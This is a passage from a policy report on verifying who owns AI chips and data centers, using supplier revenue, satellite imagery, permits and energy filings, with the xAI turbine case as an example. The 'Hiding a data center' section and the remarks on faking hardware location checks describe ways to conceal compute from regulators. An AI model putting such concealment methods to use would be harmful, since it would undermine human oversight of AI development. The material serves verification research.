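Google sets the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data explains. Amazon does more of the work itself. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs, which develops Trainium with some help from Marvell and Alchip. The largest user of Trainium is Anthropic.

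Broadcom has six customers for custom accelerators. Jon Peddie Research lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Fujitsu and the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, began shipping between May and July 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕* (2026). The table's figures for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership, and Amazon disclosed its own.

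| Chip | Outside design partner | Main users | Known volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom | Google and its cloud customers, including Anthropic | About 2 million a year in 2024 and 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Marvell and Alchip, in smaller roles | Anthropic and Amazon | 1.4 million by February 2026 |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom | Meta | Hundreds of thousands |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Broadcom | OpenAI | First shipments in mid-2026 |
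| Microsoft Maia | Unclear | Microsoft | No reliable public figure |

Some analysts expect more than 4 million TPUs in 2026. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, each with about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed, equal roughly 930,000 H100s, or about a quarter of Google's TPU stock. The claim that outsiders cannot count custom chips is currently true of Microsoft's Maia. Google's program is much larger, and an investigator could learn far more from its suppliers.

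### Records at the suppliers

Undeclared accelerators would be hard to detect from TSMC's wafer orders, because even an extra 100,000 would hardly change the total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity for AI chips in 2025. Apple alone probably used more of the newest wafers than all four combined.

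The same four companies used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Few other products need either, so a large undeclared order would be much easier to notice. The remaining 13% of packaging capacity limited how many chips TSMC could package for Meta, Microsoft and everyone else that year.

These orders would give officials some warning. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. Installation can take much longer. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors the company could ship significantly more chips but worried whether customers would put them to use on time. A supplier's records therefore show roughly how many chips a company has received, but it may be running fewer.

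Epoch AI estimated packaging and memory use without access to TSMC's order books, by multiplying its own chip counts by the amount each chip needs. These estimates therefore can't confirm the chip counts. A regulator with access to the real orders could check the chip counts against them.

Google's and Amazon's accounts are also not much help in estimating how many chips are in production. Google's unfinished TPUs and Amazon's unfinished Trainium chips stay with outside partners and don't appear on either company's balance sheet. Nvidia, by contrast, had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, from which Epoch AI could estimate how many chips were finished but unsold or still in production. For TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI had to use Broadcom's sales forecast, and estimated 441,000 with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

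### How Epoch AI counts TPUs

Epoch AI's main evidence about TPUs is Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom sold $12.2 billion of AI semiconductors in its 2024 financial year, and its managers said custom accelerators made up 65% to 70% of such sales, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Google and Meta were the main customers. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

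Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $20 billion in 2025, of which about $13 billion came from custom accelerators. Analysts' estimates suggest that Google accounted for around 90% of the custom accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion. Google's total capital spending grew by roughly 75% that year. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, Google spent between $12 billion and $13 billion on TPUs.

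The next step is the price of a chip. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and smaller parts, and then estimates Broadcom's profit margin. If Google spends *S* dollars on chips that cost Broadcom *c* dollars each to make, and Broadcom keeps a fraction *m* of the price as gross profit, the number of chips is

*N* = *S* × (1 − *m*) / *c*.

A TPUv7 costs Broadcom between $4,600 and $5,500. If the chip costs $4,800 and Broadcom's margin is 60%, Google pays $12,000, which is Epoch AI's median price.

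The margin is a trade secret. Epoch AI puts it between 50% and 65%, based on an analyst's estimate of 55% and on remarks by Tan, who firmly rejected a suggestion that it was as low as 45% to 50%. Suppose Google spent $12 billion only on TPUv7s, which cost $4,800 each to make. It would get 1.25 million chips at a 50% margin and 875,000 at 65%. The difference of 375,000 chips has as much computing power as CoreWeave's fleet had at the end of 2025.

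Epoch AI also has to judge which models Broadcom was making. The TPUv6e costs Google about $4,100, so $12 billion buys almost three times as many TPUv6e chips as TPUv7 chips. Google publishes little about the mix, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026 it concluded from these conversations that production had moved to newer models sooner than it had assumed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that this revision, which also lowered the assumed margins, raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5% and their computing power by 36%. A government that required companies to report only the number of their chips would miss most of such an increase in computing power.

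### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI estimates that Google had almost 4 million H100-equivalents of TPUs at the end of 2025, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The width of that interval, 1.4 million, is larger than Oracle's whole fleet of about 1 million and roughly equal to the fleets of CoreWeave and xAI combined. It is 14 times the size of the smallest cluster that the 2023 US executive order required companies to report.

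This estimate is accurate enough to show that Google is the largest owner. Google also has about a million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, so even at the low end of the interval it owns more than Microsoft's 3.4 million. But if Google declared 3.2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs and really had 4.4 million, nobody could refute the declaration with public evidence.

The interval also depends on Epoch AI having chosen the right method. Nobody can test this for TPUs, because Google doesn't publish a total. Nvidia and Amazon have disclosed some of theirs:

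| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to early 2026 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

The Hopper estimate agrees with Nvidia's figure partly because Epoch AI adjusted the prices it used after seeing that figure. Even so, the estimates are much closer for Nvidia than for Amazon. Nvidia sells its chips openly and reports the revenue, while Amazon had not reported its internal Trainium sales and did not report a total until February 2026.

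Epoch AI had estimated the Trainium2 total from two large data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and statements by Amazon suggested that the two sites held about a million chips at the end of 2025, which fits well with Amazon's later figure. The error came mainly from guessing how many chips Amazon had elsewhere. In a later version of the calculation, Epoch AI assumed that the two sites held roughly 58% of all Trainium2 chips and estimated a total of 1.9 million. If Amazon's total is right, the two sites' share was closer to 74%.

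A forecast based on manufacturing did better. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was four times that of 2024, which implies another 275,000 chips in 2024 and a two-year total of just under 1.4 million. One accurate forecast could be luck, but there is good reason to trust packaging data more, because a packaging line's output includes every chip, wherever the owner installs it.

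TPUs should be easier to estimate than Trainium was, since Broadcom reports its revenue and sells Google the finished chip. Amazon's partners do less of the work on Trainium and reportedly earn much less from it. If a company brought the whole design process in-house, analysts would have no partner's revenue to work from, only the records of the foundry and the memory makers.

### When Google sells or rents its TPUs

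Google no longer keeps all its TPUs. Thomas Kurian, the head of its cloud business, said Google rents them through its cloud, sells them to customers for their own data centers, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*.

When a firm rents out chips it designed, a government can also ask the customer about them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to one million TPUs through Google's cloud, with well over a gigawatt of capacity starting in 2026, according to Computing's *Anthropic plans to train Claude using Google Cloud TPUs and services*. An auditor could use Anthropic's bills to confirm that Google has at least as much capacity as Anthropic uses, but the bills don't cover the TPUs that Google uses itself.

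A sale leaves better evidence because the buyer keeps its own records and can account for the chips without relying on Google. Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* reports that, according to the finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, Alphabet first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026. She did not name the customers. Google still keeps most of its TPUs for itself and its cloud.

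Google's TPU sales could grow quickly. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI allows 1,700 watts for each TPUv7 and the equipment around it. At that rate, 3.2 gigawatts would be about 1.9 million chips, nearly as many as Google took for itself in 2025. This comparison is rough because newer models may need a different amount of power.

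Broadcom's revenue also becomes harder to interpret as it gains customers. Its AI semiconductor sales reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026, according to Broadcom (2026), and Toyo Keizai reports that custom accelerators accounted for 73%. That is about $12.2 billion, nearly as much as in the whole of 2025. Broadcom shipped large numbers of TPUv7s to both Google and Anthropic that quarter. An analyst who assigns 10% of the custom-accelerator revenue to the wrong company would misattribute about 100,000 TPUv7s. Outsiders may therefore know less about Google's fleet than before, until the buyers report how many chips they hold.

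Some buyers also depend on Google more than others. Google provided a $3.2 billion financial guarantee for its deal with Fluidstack, a London cloud company, according to DonanımHaber's *Google, yapay zeka çiplerini ilk kez dış müşterilere açıyor*. Fluidstack has more reason to avoid a dispute with Google than Apple or Oracle, which are both TPU clients according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026).

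It can also be unclear whether a customer owns the chips it uses. Meta runs AI models for its products on TPUs, but Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* says, despite its title, that outsiders don't know where those chips are. Meta reportedly signed a multi-year rental agreement. An official who could read the contract would know whom to ask about the chips.

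Google had nearly 100 TPU customers by November 2026, including trading firms, retailers and universities, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026). Most of these customers probably rent the chips. If many of them start buying, some will eventually resell their TPUs, and the government will have to track the chips from owner to owner as it does Nvidia's.

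### Rules for foundries and packaging firms

BIS already requires foundries and packaging firms to find out whose chips they are making. Its due-diligence rules of January 2025 presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data center accelerators. A manufacturer can overcome the presumption if the designer has approved or authorized status or, in some cases, if a qualified factory attests to the characteristics of the finished chip. The rules make it harder for a restricted company to order accelerators and pass them off as something else.

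In November 2026 BIS closed some of these routes. The changes apply to designers whose location or ultimate parent company is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any of three groups of countries that include China. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized itself, because an attestation about the chip is no longer enough (National Law Review, 2026). Manufacturers have to check where both the designer and its parent are located, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by opening a design office in Europe. Projects like ByteDance's work with Broadcom would need this scrutiny.

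BIS also added a license requirement for exporting, reexporting or transferring covered accelerators to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorized.

None of this gives the US government a count of the chips in American data centers. TSMC has to establish who designed a chip and whether it may ship it, but once it has done that for Google, the rules do not require it to report how many TPUs Google received. The rules apply when chips move across borders or change hands abroad, so they do not cover what happens after a TPU arrives in Ohio and Google assigns it to one of its own teams.

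BIS does collect quantities under another part of the November rule. Companies that use an exemption for American-owned operations in the five named countries must report each month what they shipped, to whom, in what quantity and with what processing performance. A hyperscaler that sends covered accelerators to its own data center in Singapore should therefore have to report them, even if it designed them itself, but it does not have to file this report for the same chips in Virginia.

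A similar domestic reporting duty for TPUs would need to cover only one more company, Broadcom. It is based in California, so the US government could require it to report deliveries without Taiwan's help. Officials would compare its figures with Google's declared inventory, allowing for chips that had failed, been retired or gone abroad. This would establish the number of TPUs to within a few percent, while outsiders now know it only to within 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's partners do less of the work on its chips, so the government would probably need packaging records from TSMC as well. TSMC may resist, since those records show how fast each of its customers is growing.

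### Safeguards that a company builds for itself

Hardware safeguards are less convincing when the company under inspection designed the hardware. Nvidia designs the system of secret keys that its GPUs would use in a location check, but another company usually owns the GPUs, so an owner who wanted to fake a reply would have to defeat Nvidia's protections. Google, by contrast, designs the TPU, decides how the chip stores its key, writes the chip's basic software and owns the building that houses it.

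A quick reply would still show that some device holding the key was nearby, but not how many chips there were. Google could give several keys to one machine, or leave 10,000 chips off the list, and no server would check for those chips. Nothing suggests that Google has done this, but an inspector who has to trust Google not to do it learns little from the check.

Much of the problem would go away if the packaging firm recorded each chip's identifier before delivery and gave the list to a regulator, because Google could then no longer leave chips out. Inspectors could pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips, as CNAS has proposed for exports. They would also need independent engineers to examine how the TPU stores and uses its key, so Google would have to open one of its most valuable designs to outsiders.

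Companies have little legal reason to accept this. The Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips. To include custom chips, a rule would have to apply to any accelerator above a certain performance level, whether or not it is sold.

Customers may push Google to accept some outside verification. In November 2026 it announced the TPU 8tx, a system for governments and regulated companies that keeps a customer's data and model weights isolated even while the chips process them. Banks and government agencies that rely on this protection will want someone other than Google to confirm that it works, and a regulator could use the same reviewers. The 8tx also uses host processors from AMD, which could in principle keep a second record of the accelerators attached to each machine, although Google would still control the software that reads it.

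TPUs that Google sells are easier to check. If Anthropic owns chips that Google designed, neither company controls the whole system, so a false location report would require one to deceive the other or both to cooperate.

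## Observing self-built data centers from outside

A company that designs its own chips can keep most of its records private, but it has to house the chips in a building. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs equipment to bring in power and remove heat. Much of that equipment stands outdoors, and researchers, journalists and environmental lawyers have used it to find data centers and estimate their size.

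### Images from above

Epoch AI looks for data centers in satellite images by checking around large buildings for cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The combination is distinctive, though a factory might have any one of them. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

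The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters, and recent images that sharp cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an observer who notices the cleared land may have a year or more before the machines start.

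Analysts can also use the images to check company statements. In April 2025 the Emirati firm Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, then later gave December 2026 as the date for an initial phase.

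Finding an unknown site is harder than watching a known one, and Epoch AI usually starts with a hint. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. Amazon's standard design is also difficult to measure because it has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

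Ordinary images rarely show whether a finished site is running, but heat images can. Journalists have used drones with thermal cameras to see which generators were hot. The British company SatVu (2025) takes thermal images from orbit at a resolution of 3.5 meters, and advertised one as revealing activity inside a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, which belonged to a bitcoin mining company. A heat image can show that a building is using a lot of power, but it would look much the same whether the machines inside were mining bitcoin or training a model.

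### Power requests, permits and tax files

A request for a grid connection can become public before construction begins. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts for its Colossus data center and had asked for another 150. But requests show only what developers hope to build, and developers often approach several utilities about one project, so adding up the requests will count some data centers two or three times.

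Air permits are more reliable because they describe particular machines. Diesel generators pollute, so data centers normally need a permit for them, which lists their number and capacity. Owners have often sized their generators to carry the whole site at peak load, but Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI sites, where the backup can be far smaller than the load. Permit applications for gas turbines often also include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned.

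Permit files exist before the equipment does, so they give earlier warning than an image of the finished site. But they go out of date when a company changes its plans, and some local governments don't put them online. Tax files can fill gaps. Epoch AI used a tax-relief agreement to learn about the Goodnight data center in Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building. The Texas Comptroller also publishes a list of data centers, which infrastructureresearch's *The Machine That Builds the Machine* cites for a site held by Galaxy Helios II LLC. Such a file shows which company claims the tax relief, but that company may not own or use the chips.

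Companies sometimes publish the most useful figures themselves. For example, Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of GPUs for the Stargate campus in Abilene. Outsiders can rarely learn the number of chips any other way, but a developer's figures may describe what it plans to build rather than what it has built, as Khazna's announcements show.

### Epoch AI's data center project

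Epoch AI combines these sources in a public database that it launched in November 2025. The database then covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI mainly looks for large data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, and it expects many sites below 100 megawatts to be missing.

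To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and multiplies them by the heat each can remove, which it infers from the type of unit, its size and its fans. It divides the result by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. This gives the IT power, the electricity available to the computers:

IT power = units × capacity per unit / cooling overhead.

The whole site needs more power than its IT equipment does, because cooling also uses electricity. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI estimates total power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for everyone else.

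At Google's data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each on one building and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate was also almost exact in the one other case where it had a disclosed cooling capacity to compare with. Where it had only an indirect figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure.

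These checks are not fully independent, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing some of the reference data. For general use, it gives a more cautious figure, saying that an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five. Larger errors happen when someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

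Using several sources together narrows the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates based on reported capacity, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

### From megawatts to chips

Dividing a data center's power capacity by the power needed per chip gives an estimate of how many chips it can run. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips of roughly the H100's generation and a published capacity of about 300 megawatts in 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* put xAI's second site, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts in September 2026. At the same power per chip, that would be enough for about 631,000 H100s.

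The result is too low even for H100s, because the 300 megawatts also covered cooling, while the 946 megawatts are IT power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. At that rate, Colossus 2 could run about 728,000 H100s.

But Colossus 2 has newer chips. When Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips a site has, it looks up which models the company was probably installing at the time and calculates

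chips = IT power / (rated power per chip × overhead).

The overhead covers the other parts of the servers, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the equipment that connects them. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI calculates the server portion of the overhead from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74, based on Nvidia's GB200 system. Nvidia rates the Blackwell chip in that system at up to 1,200 watts and the one in the later GB300 at up to 1,400. The table applies the factor of 1.74 to both and counts each chip as 2.5 H100s.

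| Chip assumed | Power per chip | Chips at 946 MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, at Colossus's ratio | 1.5 kW | 631,000 | 631,000 |
| Blackwell in a GB200 | 2.09 kW | 453,000 | 1.13 million |
| Blackwell in a GB300 | 2.44 kW | 388,000 | 0.97 million |

Epoch AI's own estimate is 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Applying the old ratio to the new site would therefore overcount the chips and miss more than 40% of the computing power. The GB300 comes out worse than the GB200 because its main improvement is in 4-bit arithmetic, which an 8-bit measure does not capture.

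Misreading a chip's name can double an estimate of how many GPUs a data center has. Strictly, a GB200 is a unit with two Blackwell GPUs, but Epoch AI finds that people who write "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 single GPUs.

Outsiders can use the same arithmetic to check a company's promises. Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, has said Colossus 2 will have about 1.2 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). That many chips would need between 2.5 and 2.9 gigawatts of IT power, roughly three times Epoch AI's September figure. If images from early 2027 don't show far more cooling equipment, the chips are either somewhere else or not running.

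### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI began operating Colossus in South Memphis in June 2024, before the grid could supply all the power it wanted, and made up the difference with gas turbines on the site. Even city officials did not know how the company would power the data center, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. In the spring of 2025 the center, which represents environmental groups, had the site photographed from an airplane. The pictures showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, more than xAI had listed in its permit application and about as much as a nearby public power plant.

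The center sent the count to the county health department and asked for an emergency order to stop the turbines. Willison (2025) recounts that Memphis's mayor said only 15 were in use, but thermal images showed 33 giving off heat. xAI's side argued in a webinar that temporary equipment could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The county issued no emergency order, and in July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, one day after a satellite image showed at least 24 still there, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). By October the Federation of American Scientists could see only 12.

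xAI did much the same for Colossus 2, but put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to a note by Epoch AI's researchers that TechSpot quotes. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company in July 2025 that turbines on trailers were mobile and needed no air permit. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its long-standing view that such machines do need one. Nearly two weeks later, reporters flew a thermal drone over the site and found 15 unpermitted turbines running, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. State records showed that xAI had used 18 of its 27 since November.

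The Mississippi regulator replied that the EPA's rule did not change the exemption under state law. The EPA declined to answer questions about the turbines and referred reporters to local authorities for questions about permits. xAI did not comment. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse argued that the EPA had a legal duty to act if the state would not, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reports that the state then granted a permit for 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

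The civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data center a matter of "paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). In August xAI said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year. By October the number of turbines at issue had grown to 69, and the state had let some of the temporary ones run for another five months because the permanent ones were late. Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request that month. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She had not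 yet decided whether to order them shut down during the case.

The photographs revealed facts that xAI had not disclosed and gave the plaintiffs a basis for their case. They did little to speed up the authorities, who disagreed about the law rather than the number of turbines. Because of the exemption, xAI could also install the first 27 turbines without applying in advance, so the public learned about them later and in less detail.

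The number of turbines is a poor guide to the number of chips. The 35 turbines in Memphis averaged 12 megawatts each, the first 27 in Southaven averaged 18, and the 41 in the Mississippi permit will average 29. At those averages, 69 turbines could supply between 0.8 and 2 gigawatts. Some may be spares, and the grid may supply part of the load. 404 Media reports that when Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that 110,000 GB200s were running at Colossus 2, it relied on Musk's posts as well as pictures of connected turbines.

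Musk's posts also need checking. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, according to Earthjustice's *60 day notice of intent to sue xAI Southaven Mississippi*. In April the turbines in Southaven had a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, about half a gigawatt, by the plaintiffs' count. Either the grid and batteries were supplying the rest, or the cluster had not yet reached a gigawatt when Musk announced it.

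### Hiding a data center

xAI left its turbines in plain view. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could start with the paperwork. Companies often buy land and file permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. xAI's co-defendant in Mississippi is a subsidiary called MZX Tech LLC, so a search for xAI alone could miss documents that name only the subsidiary. Local governments sometimes defend the secrecy themselves. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used, and it released the figures only after a settlement the following year. These methods can hide the owner for months or years, but they don't hide the building.

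Generating power on site keeps a data center out of the utility's records, but it adds machines that are easy to see. Running 100,000 H100s takes 130 megawatts, which would require 11 turbines like those in Memphis, and a thermal camera would detect their exhaust.

Splitting a cluster across several sites is a better way to hide it. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. With distributed training, the sites could be much farther apart, and each would look like an ordinary data center. How small the sites would have to be depends on what observers can detect.

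Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The reason is mostly the cooling equipment:

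| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

The evidence for this limit is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also don't say how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. About 3% of smaller commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower. Screening a million such buildings for cooling towers alone would produce about 30,000 candidates, while the world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023.

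Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data center draws a steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories. The 10-megawatt limit also applies to electricity use rather than computing power, so a site that stays just below it can hold more computing power with each new generation of chips.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think observers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They get a rough ceiling from ownership data. Epoch AI can name the owner of most of the world's chips, and perhaps a million H100-equivalents would remain unexplained after further tracing.

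*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares hiding places for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A data center on the seabed would be very hard to detect once built, but hardware needs constant repairs during large training runs, and repairs are extremely difficult under water. A mine or an excavated cavity is easier to maintain, and the builder could pass off the digging as mining. The easiest disguise is an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. Such buildings should worry inspectors more than the seabed, because satellites are weakest at telling one industrial building from another.

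*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with inspections and with records from companies that supply data centers, which need many specialized parts besides chips. It acknowledges that these methods would work poorly against a well-hidden site with strong security. A government's own military could probably build one. An American company would find it harder to hide a site from American regulators, because its contractors, lenders, insurers and former employees would all have to keep quiet.

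### Energy disclosure rules

Governments also ask data center operators about their energy use, mostly to plan power supplies. Under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their power capacity and their annual energy and water use. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, 500 kilowatts corresponds to about 500 H100s, a twentieth of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. If operators comply, their reports therefore cover many sites that satellites would probably miss. Under the rules adopted in 2024, however, the public sees only national and EU-wide totals, and operators do not have to say how many accelerators they have. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

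In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) gets most of its electricity figures from utilities, which report sales by class of customer. These figures combine a data center's consumption with that of other commercial or industrial users. Early in 2024 the EIA ordered cryptocurrency miners, one group of large users, to report their electricity use directly. Miners sued over the emergency procedure that the agency had used to avoid public comment. Within weeks the EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers. It had already used other means to identify 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

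An EIA survey of data centers would be easier to defend if the agency sought public comment first. Its value to an overseer would depend on whether other agencies could see individual answers, since federal statistics are normally published as totals. The survey would also measure energy use rather than the number of chips, so officials would still have to estimate chips from energy, as Epoch AI does, with the same uncertainty about which chip models are inside.

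Texas has gone further for new sites. Since 2025, Senate Bill 6 has required customers who want 75 megawatts or more from the state's main grid to tell the utility whether they are making a similar request elsewhere in Texas. This should reduce double counting in connection requests. New customers of that size must also have equipment that lets the grid operator reduce their load in an emergency, so the state can physically cut power to a large AI site, but only to protect the grid. At Colossus's ratio of power to chips, 75 megawatts would run 50,000 H100s. The rules don't cover smaller sites, and a developer that generates all its own power has no connection to request.

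### Testing an owner's report

Suppose xAI had to declare its chips at Colossus 2 and reported 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates 1.11 million. Four in five such estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true number, which gives a range of about 0.8 to 1.6 million. The declaration would be well below that range, so a regulator would have good reason to send an inspector. The gap would not prove that xAI had under-reported, because the estimate could be off by more than a factor of 1.4, or xAI might not have filled the building yet.

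A smaller lie would probably go undetected. If xAI left out 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, the omission would amount to about 40,000 Blackwell chips. These would use roughly 85 megawatts, or 9% of the site's IT power, which is too little to detect by counting fans. The owner's electricity bills would narrow the range of estimates, but an official would still need purchase records or an inspection to find the missing chips.

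Outside observers also have trouble telling who uses a site. Epoch AI says it sometimes can't tell which company uses a data center, or how much of it, even when it has measured the building correctly, because AI developers often keep their rental agreements secret. Observers can't tell from the roof whether an integrated firm's chips are serving search customers or training a new model.

A company's total computing power is harder to check than a single site's. The best public database, Epoch AI's, covers 45% of the world's AI computing power, so Google could declare every data center in it and leave out one that Epoch AI hasn't found. A government could make this much riskier by requiring each large owner to list the address and power capacity of all its sites. A company that left one out would then have made a false statement, which a single satellite image, a local permit or a former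 employee could expose.

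## Conditions placed on chip exports and Gulf deals through US cloud companies

A company that wants to install American AI chips abroad often needs an export license, and US officials can attach conditions to that license. The US government has used this power more than any other power to set terms for large chip owners. Its broadest attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, days before leaving office.

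### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, to any country. Officials would judge applications by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security requirements the recipient had accepted. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Companies could export almost freely to 19 low-risk destinations and hardly at all to 25 embargoed ones, including China. Every other country could receive chips up to a limit.

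A large company could also build data centers in the middle group of countries if it was approved and kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country. To place the remaining 25% in the middle group, it would have needed sites in at least four of those countries.

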